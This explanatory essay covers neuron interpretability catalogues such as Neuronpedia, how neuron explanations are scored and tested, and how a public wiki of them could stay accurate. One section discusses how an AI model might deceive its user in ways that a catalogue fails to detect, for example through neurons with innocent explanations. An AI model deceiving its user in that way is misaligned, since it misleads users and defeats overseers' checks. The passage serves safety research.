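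Their intervention scoring measures how well a description fits such an effect. The subject model continues a prompt once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is as a summary. The score is the average rise in the logarithm of this probability:

score = E[log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | normal text)]

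A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word, which would be very easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared only interventions that changed the output probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem meaningless from their example texts may have effects that are easy to describe.

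### Single neurons with measurable effects

Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed an answer, but Arora and colleagues did. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Transluce's catalogue describes one neuron in layer 23 as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. For most of the questions, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for example) by multiplying this neuron's activation by a factor between 0, which switches it off, and 2.

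This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues. The neuron seems to determine whether the model names a capital, but not which one. Huang and colleagues' swap test on capitals used only prompts that asked for a capital, so a neuron like this would probably have had a similar value in all of them, and swapping it would have changed little. The two studies also used different models and selection methods. Arora and colleagues picked this neuron because they had calculated that it strongly influenced the answers, so it is not typical of the catalogue.

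Their experiment also included neurons with good explanations but no visible effect. For the Dallas question, they altered each of the six groups of neurons in turn. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as the group's label suggested. But altering the six neurons in the "state" group, whose explanations were about the word "state" and statehood, never changed the top answer, even when the researchers multiplied their activations by up to 4 in either direction. These changes may have shifted the probabilities of other answers, or other neurons may have compensated.

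Some neurons have a clear effect that would not appear in the output-token lists on a catalogue page. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident but rarely change its preferred word. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output vectors, but these have almost no effect when converted directly into logits.

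Entropy neurons work through normalisation, a step just before the model calculates the logits. The model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of how widely its entries vary. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 entries, and about a dozen directions in it make almost no difference to the logits. These neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the vector larger, so the model divides it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together.

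Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron causes all the logits to halve, the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin.

To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the divisor change and then holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the model's prediction error was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the divisor could not change. They found such neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that move the model's predictions towards or away from simple word frequency by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token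 is in general.

A single neuron can have a larger effect if a researcher changes its activation enough. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the output from English to Chinese, and one in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model multiply instead of add. Liu compares the strength of the intervention to the dose of a drug. A small change does nothing, a medium one changes the model's behaviour, and a large one reduces the output to repetitive or scrambled text.

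The dose *g* is the length of what the researcher adds along the neuron's output vector, divided by the length of the residual stream vector. The two vectors are usually almost at right angles to begin with, so the cosine of the angle between the new residual stream vector and the neuron's output vector is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Switching the language or the arithmetic operation required a cosine of roughly 0.3, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.31. In the Qwen and Llama models, the text usually became incoherent at doses between 1.4 and 1.7, which leaves a wide range of doses for control. In some Gemma models it became incoherent at about 0.31, which leaves almost no range. Researchers who used one fixed dose everywhere could therefore classify the same neuron as useless, controlling or destructive, depending on the dose they chose.

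Liu also predicted in advance whether 15 other neurons could control a behaviour without ruining the text. Eleven predictions were right, but always giving the more common answer would have been right ten times, so this is weak support for the theory. More importantly for a catalogue, most of the neurons contributed very little to the residual stream at their normal activations. The experiments therefore show what a neuron can do at a much higher activation than usual, which may differ from what it does when the model reads ordinary text. The experiment on Arora and colleagues' neuron is better evidence of normal use, because removing or doubling an activation is a much smaller change.

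### From a catalogue to safety

OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to write and score them, because they only describe a correlation. Two properties that nearly always occur together in ordinary text, such as an apology and the word "sorry", can occur separately in unusual text, and a test on ordinary text may not show which one the neuron responds to.

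The situations that matter most for safety are likely to be rare in web text. For example, a developer might want to know what a model does when it has a reason to mislead its user. A collection of web pages contains few examples of that, but many novels, court reports and news articles about liars. A neuron with the explanation "deception" may respond only to such passages and stay inactive when the model itself writes something false. Finding the neuron would therefore not show that the model deceives anyone, and switching it off might only make the model worse at discussing texts about liars.

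Failing to find a deception neuron doesn't show that the model can't deceive. The model might represent deception across many neurons, none of them mainly about deception. It might also deceive by combining neurons with innocent explanations, such as one for what the reader already believes and one for which answer the reader wants to hear. OpenAI pointed out that neurons could represent concepts for which people have no words, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons.

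The text collection may also contain nothing that activates the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that had never activated in the data behind Neuronpedia's pages. They wrote new inputs using the features' output-based descriptions and the tokens the features affected most. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward-layer features. In most successful cases, the input was a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Changing the collection can also activate such features. EleutherAI found that 15% of the features in a Gemma 2 9B SAE never activated, but the share fell to 1% on a collection closer to the model's training data.

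How much we can learn from a missing label depends on how likely the catalogue would be to contain it if the model could deceive. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can deceive in a particular way. If a catalogue would label a relevant neuron in 10% of models that can, finding no label lowers the 50% only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If it would do so in 95% of them, the figure falls to about 5%. (Both calculations assume that the label never appears for a model that can't deceive.)

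Nobody seems to have measured this rate for a public catalogue of neurons. Researchers could estimate it by training some models to deceive in known ways, then asking people who don't know which models those are to look for the relevant neurons. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its methods still had "a long way to go" before they could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

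## What would keep a public wiki of neurons accurate and useful?

Volunteers can't write an entry for every neuron by hand. At three minutes per explanation, slightly less than Transluce's expert needed, explaining all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take 15,360 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work. Neuronpedia's users had submitted about 10,000 explanations by 2025, which would cover about 3% of the model even if each had explained a different GPT-2 XL neuron.

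Newer models have far more neurons. Qwen3-32B, an open model Alibaba released in 2025, has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each. The table applies the same assumptions to this model and to all the neurons on Neuronpedia in late 2026, with scoring at the game's price of $0.24.

| | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B | All neurons on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 307,200 | 1,638,400 | 8.6 million |
| Hours to write one explanation each | 15,360 | 81,920 | 430,000 |
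| Cost of scoring each explanation once | $73,728 | $393,216 | about $2.1 million |
| Share that 10,000 explanations would cover | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Qwen3-32B's neurons are gated, so describing positive and negative activations separately would double its figures. But few people need an entry for every neuron, and volunteers' work is much more useful if researchers choose the neurons first. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons when they traced how Llama answers the question about Dallas, and a volunteer could write explanations for all of them in 13 hours.

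### Neuronpedia since the game

In March 2025, Lin published Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of its data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and similar units, over 3 billion activations, and over 50 million explanations, nearly all of which were written by language models.

Publishing the data makes the catalogue easier to check, because anyone who doubts a score can download the stored activations and recalculate it. Anyone can also run a copy of the site with their own model, privately or in public, and the catalogue could survive if the original site closed. However, copies can become inconsistent, because a correction in one doesn't automatically reach the others. Lin partly addressed this with a shared collection of datasets, where researchers can contribute explanations that every copy can import.

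By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. It had also become a collection of research tools, many from Anthropic, for tracing a model's calculations or changing its behaviour. Most of its pages described SAE features and other learned directions.

The site then returned to neurons on a large scale. In a November 2026 headline on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models (ten, according to the site's introduction) and 1.3 million "community explanations". Outside groups or individual users probably produced most of these explanations with language models rather than by hand. At three minutes each, writing 1.3 million by hand would have taken 65,000 hours, and the game collected fewer than 1% as many. Even if each explanation was about a different neuron, they would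 cover only 15% of the total.

### What people still add

Visitors to Neuronpedia can still write an explanation, vote, comment, test a unit on their own sentences, and add it to a list. They can also request a new automated explanation, as a user did for the Llama feature about games. The user chose the feature and the explainer but did not write any of the explanation. The feature's page had no comments, and the feature was not in any list.

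Lists are probably the most useful of these contributions for researchers, because they can record that several units belong together. Joseph Bloom used them to share groups of features from his own research. A test sentence is also useful, but only if the site saves it with the entry. Otherwise the next visitor has to rediscover the same exception.

The site now asks volunteers for harder work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced a tool with two models, one that translates activations into English and one that translates the English back into activations. Because its explanations are sometimes wrong, they asked for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. They also invited people to train new versions and improve the training method. They said some of this work requires little experience, but asked people not to paste the task into an AI coding assistant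 and submit whatever it produced.

### Three crowd projects that worked

One early player said that Neuronpedia reminded them of Foldit, a game about protein structures that researchers at the University of Washington launched in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and after every move an energy function estimates how stable the new shape is. Natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes, so lower energy earns a higher score. In 2011, players' models helped researchers work out the structure of a monkey virus protein, which other methods had failed to do for over a decade. The score is only a guide, so designs still need to be tested in the laboratory. Foldit's researchers made 146 of the players' own protein designs there and reported in 2019 that 56 of them folded into stable single molecules.

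Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asked volunteers to classify photographs of about 900,000 galaxies, for example as spiral or elliptical. Dozens of people typically classified each galaxy without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers compared a sample of the results with classifications by professional astronomers. When volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, the researchers tested for bias by showing them mirror images of the same galaxies. Volunteers still chose "anticlockwise" too often, which showed that the excess came from human bias.

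Lin modelled his plan for researchers on databases of genes, proteins and diseases, according to his funding request on Manifund. In the Gene Wiki, a crowdsourced project that began in 2008, software used existing databases to create thousands of short Wikipedia articles about human genes, and people then expanded them from published research. Contributors summarise experiments that other scientists have carried out and reviewed, so they don't have to discover what a gene does themselves. Readers can check a sentence by following its citation. Structured facts, such as a gene's position in the genome, later moved to Wikidata, a companion database that software can keep up to date.

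### Which of their conditions do neurons meet?

Explanations of neurons can be scored automatically, as protein shapes are in Foldit, but the scores are less dependable. Foldit's energy function scores every shape of a protein by the same rule, whoever made it. A simulation score depends on which passages the software happens to draw, and van der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw could completely change which features ranked highest. A game that rewards small improvements in such a score will partly reward luck. Scoring every explanation of a neuron on the same large sample would help, as would a measure that can detect explanations that are too broad.

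A volunteer can test whether a neuron activates on a new sentence by typing the sentence in, and gets the exact activation within seconds. In this respect neurons are easier to study than proteins, because somebody has to make a protein to find out whether its design is stable. The difficulty is knowing which sentences to try and deciding when an explanation has passed enough tests.

Foldit's players could also assume that most of their proteins had a definite structure to find, whereas researchers still disagree about whether neurons have a definite meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2023 catalogue, who now works at the AI company Goodfire. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random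 sample of 500 have one main meaning.

One of Cammarata's examples, from an image model, is a neuron that activates on the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a neuron with unrelated meanings. He proposes that it detects pointy objects, since it also activates on cats' faces and pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, because activation on the dobermann would have proved him wrong. If the neuron detected animals and vehicles, it should have activated on the dobermann.

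A sample of 500 is large enough for a reasonably precise estimate. If the judgements are right, the share of GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning is probably between 66% and 74%, or roughly 203,000 to 227,000 neurons. The judgements themselves are much less certain, because an inventive enough reader or language model can find a theme in almost anything. Neel Nanda doubts that such explanations can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. He points out that a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when it activates together with another neuron. A neuron with one main meaning may also have other, rarer meanings.

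Galaxy Zoo's method would work better for checking explanations than for writing them. Forty people can independently answer "Does this passage fit the explanation?" and software can combine their answers, as *Beyond Top Activations* does for pictures. If 40 people each wrote an explanation instead, somebody would have to decide which ones meant the same thing. A wiki could also borrow the mirror-image test by occasionally showing volunteers an explanation that belongs to a different neuron and counting how often they accept it. If they accepted 30% of these wrong explanations, approval from most of a page's visitors would be weak evidence that its explanation was right.

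Checking a sample is also the one task that doesn't grow with the catalogue. If reviewers check *n* entries chosen at random and classify each as right or wrong, the margin of error for the whole catalogue (at 95% confidence) is at most about

1/√n

Auditing a random sample of 400 entries would estimate the wiki's error rate to within about 5 percentage points. If three people each spent ten minutes on each sampled entry, the audit would take 200 hours, whether the wiki had 307,200 entries or 8.6 million. It wouldn't find most of the wrong entries, but readers would know how much to trust an entry they hadn't checked. Separate audits of early and late layers, or of different explainers, would show where the wiki was least accurate.

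The Gene Wiki's condition is the hardest to meet because most neurons have never appeared in a paper, so editors have nothing to summarise. A few neurons do have published experiments that an editor could summarise and cite, such as the one in Llama that influences whether the model names a state or its capital, and the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. A wiki of neurons would therefore have to store the experiments themselves and not just conclusions about them. GPT-2 XL alone has about 15 times as many neurons as people have protein-coding genes, and unlike those genes, it may no longer be studied in 50 years.

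### Keeping an entry up to date

An entry describes a neuron in one particular set of weights. If a company trains a new version of its model from scratch, neuron 2478 in layer 6 will be unrelated to the old neuron 2478. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input and output weights, would not change the layer's output, so training can put a given function at any number.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so many neurons may keep their behaviour, but an editor can't assume this about any one of them. Neuronpedia avoids this assumption by listing the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B as separate models. To find out which entries could be reused, maintainers could run both versions on the same passages and calculate the correlation between each neuron's activations in the two. Where the correlation was close to 1, the new page could show the old explanation,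 labelled as inherited. The other neurons would need new explanations. The passages should include conversations as well as web pages, since a neuron could behave the same in both versions on news articles but differently in a chat.

The software that runs the model can also introduce errors. In August 2026, Lin released the engine that now runs Neuronpedia (*Introducing*, 2026). The engine can read activations at 34 standard points in a model. Lin compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and he plans to repeat the comparisons periodically. He found several incorrect outputs in the other tools and helped to fix them. A wiki entry based on one of those outputs could have been wrong even if its author had reasoned correctly.

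Explanations also go out of date because the methods that write them improve. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, released an automated method that considers which output tokens a feature makes more likely, so it is better at recognising features that promote a particular next token. Five months later, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that another new method had been used to relabel many features of Google's Gemma 2 models. The update covered 26 sets of about 16,000 to 131,000 features each. If it replaced every label in those sets, it replaced about 1.6 million, which would have taken people around 79,000 hours at three minutes per label.

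Machines can do this part of the upkeep, but a wiki should keep the old labels with their dates. A researcher may have chosen features for an experiment because of their labels at the time, and readers of the published paper would need to see those labels. Readers could also use the history to check whether changes to a label had improved it.

### When should an explanation get a new score?

Lin wanted the game to rescore a neuron's explanations whenever somebody found text that activated it more strongly than any saved example. This would help, but weaker activations that contradict an explanation should also lead to a new score, as should text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron.

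Adding the passages volunteers find to the old test set would bias an explanation's score. Suppose a neuron's page has 20 activating passages and the explanation fits 18 of them, so its recall is 0.90. A volunteer looking for exceptions finds 20 more activating passages, of which the explanation fits only 4. Recall on all 40 is 22/40, or 0.55. Because half of these passages came from a search for exceptions, 0.55 is a poor estimate of how often the explanation fits on ordinary text. The harder people searched for mistakes in an entry, the lower it would score, even if it was one of the best in the catalogue.

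It would be better to keep two sets of evidence for each neuron. The first is a random sample, with nothing added by hand, used to score explanations. The second is a list of passages that earlier explanations failed to account for. Programmers similarly save the input that caused a bug and rerun it after every later change. A new explanation would have to improve the score on the random sample, and the page would show how many of the saved passages it accounted for.

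A wiki needs to rescore all of a neuron's explanations at the same time, or an old one could stay on top only because its test was easier. This makes rescoring expensive. Lin and Chanin note that automated explanations can be costly with the most capable models and that scoring costs even more. A site with little money could rescore only the pages that people visit or where someone has reported an exception, and mark the other scores with their date.

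### The fields of a dependable entry

Most of the problems in earlier sections are easier to notice if the entry records how the contributor arrived at the explanation. The table shows a possible complete entry for the invented neuron that responds to lengths of time. All values in the table are also invented.

| Field | Sample entry | What a reader can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact name and release, with a code calculated from the weights file | applying the entry to a retrained or fine-tuned model |
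| Text collection | 10 million tokens: half web pages, a quarter novels, a quarter chats | mistaking a pattern in one kind of text for a general one |
| Explanation | units of time in phrases like "for 20 minutes", strongest in recipes | |
| Author | a volunteer, 3 May 2026, who had seen GPT-4's explanation first | counting a copied answer as independent agreement |
| Score and method | correlation of 0.58 on a random sample; 0.02 with another neuron's explanation | comparing scores from different tests |
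| Known counterexamples | "away for the summer" activates it; "a loan for 12 months" does not | trusting the explanation where it has already failed |
| Intervention results | activation set to 0 in 200 recipes: no more effect than for random neurons | assuming that the model relies on the neuron |
| Status | partly understood; nobody has explained "for the summer" | treating a partial explanation as complete |

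Neuronpedia already records several of these. Its page for one feature of Qwen3-32B lists the explainer (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), the explainer's prompt, the SAE, and the text used, which was 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each (about 2.1 million tokens in total) from a public collection. A feature as rare as the one for "game" would activate roughly 900 times in this much text, but one that activated once in a million tokens would do so only about twice.

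A reader can't tell from "Shawn, Dawn, Darren, dopamine" whether the feature should activate on "Sean", "Karen" or "adrenaline", so nobody could test the explanation. The details of where it came from are good, but they don't make up for this. Two or three known counterexamples would probably help more than a longer list of words.

A model's displayed name may not identify it reliably. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page showed two of Google's models as "Gemma-4-E2B", although the identifier of one of them was "GEMMA-4-E4B". A person would probably guess that this was a typing mistake, but someone copying the displayed name into a spreadsheet might attach an explanation to the wrong model. Labelling each model with a code calculated from its weights file would prevent this, because the code changes if any weight changes.

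Neuronpedia may publicly credit votes and explanations to the contributor's username, but people can change their usernames or ask the site to delete their data at any time. These rights are reasonable, but they mean that an entry has to include its evidence, since readers can't rely on the author's reputation or on being able to ask the author later. It is still worth recording whether the author was a person or a model, and whether they had seen an earlier answer.

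A page should name the scoring method beside a score such as 80, because new methods can measure quite different things. Lin and Chanin added three in 2026. In the one that worked best, the new tool writes its own explanation of an SAE feature directly from the feature's vector, and software compares the last paragraph of that explanation with the stored one. The score is the similarity between the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. This method doesn't test whether either explanation predicts the feature's activations, so two explanations could get a high score for resembling each other and both be wrong. Lin and Chanin called the method "extremely hacky" and warned readers not to rely on these early results.

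Researchers can now collect intervention results for every neuron in a model. For *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Visitors can look up any neuron by its layer and number and read both full replies.

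This covers every neuron in the model, but with only one question. A neuron whose two replies were normal may still have a large effect on arithmetic or translation. A strange reply may also be due more to the size of the push than to the neuron's usual role, as Liu's work on doses suggests. An entry should therefore include the prompt, the size of the push, the result for random neurons and the experiments that showed no effect.

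Neuronpedia's game lacked the last field. If Cammarata's estimate is right, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons don't have one main meaning. Some of them will need a list of meanings, and others will need to be marked "not understood", since an empty page may only mean that nobody has looked. A useful "not understood" entry includes who tried, how long they spent, and which explanations they ruled out, so that the next person can start from there.
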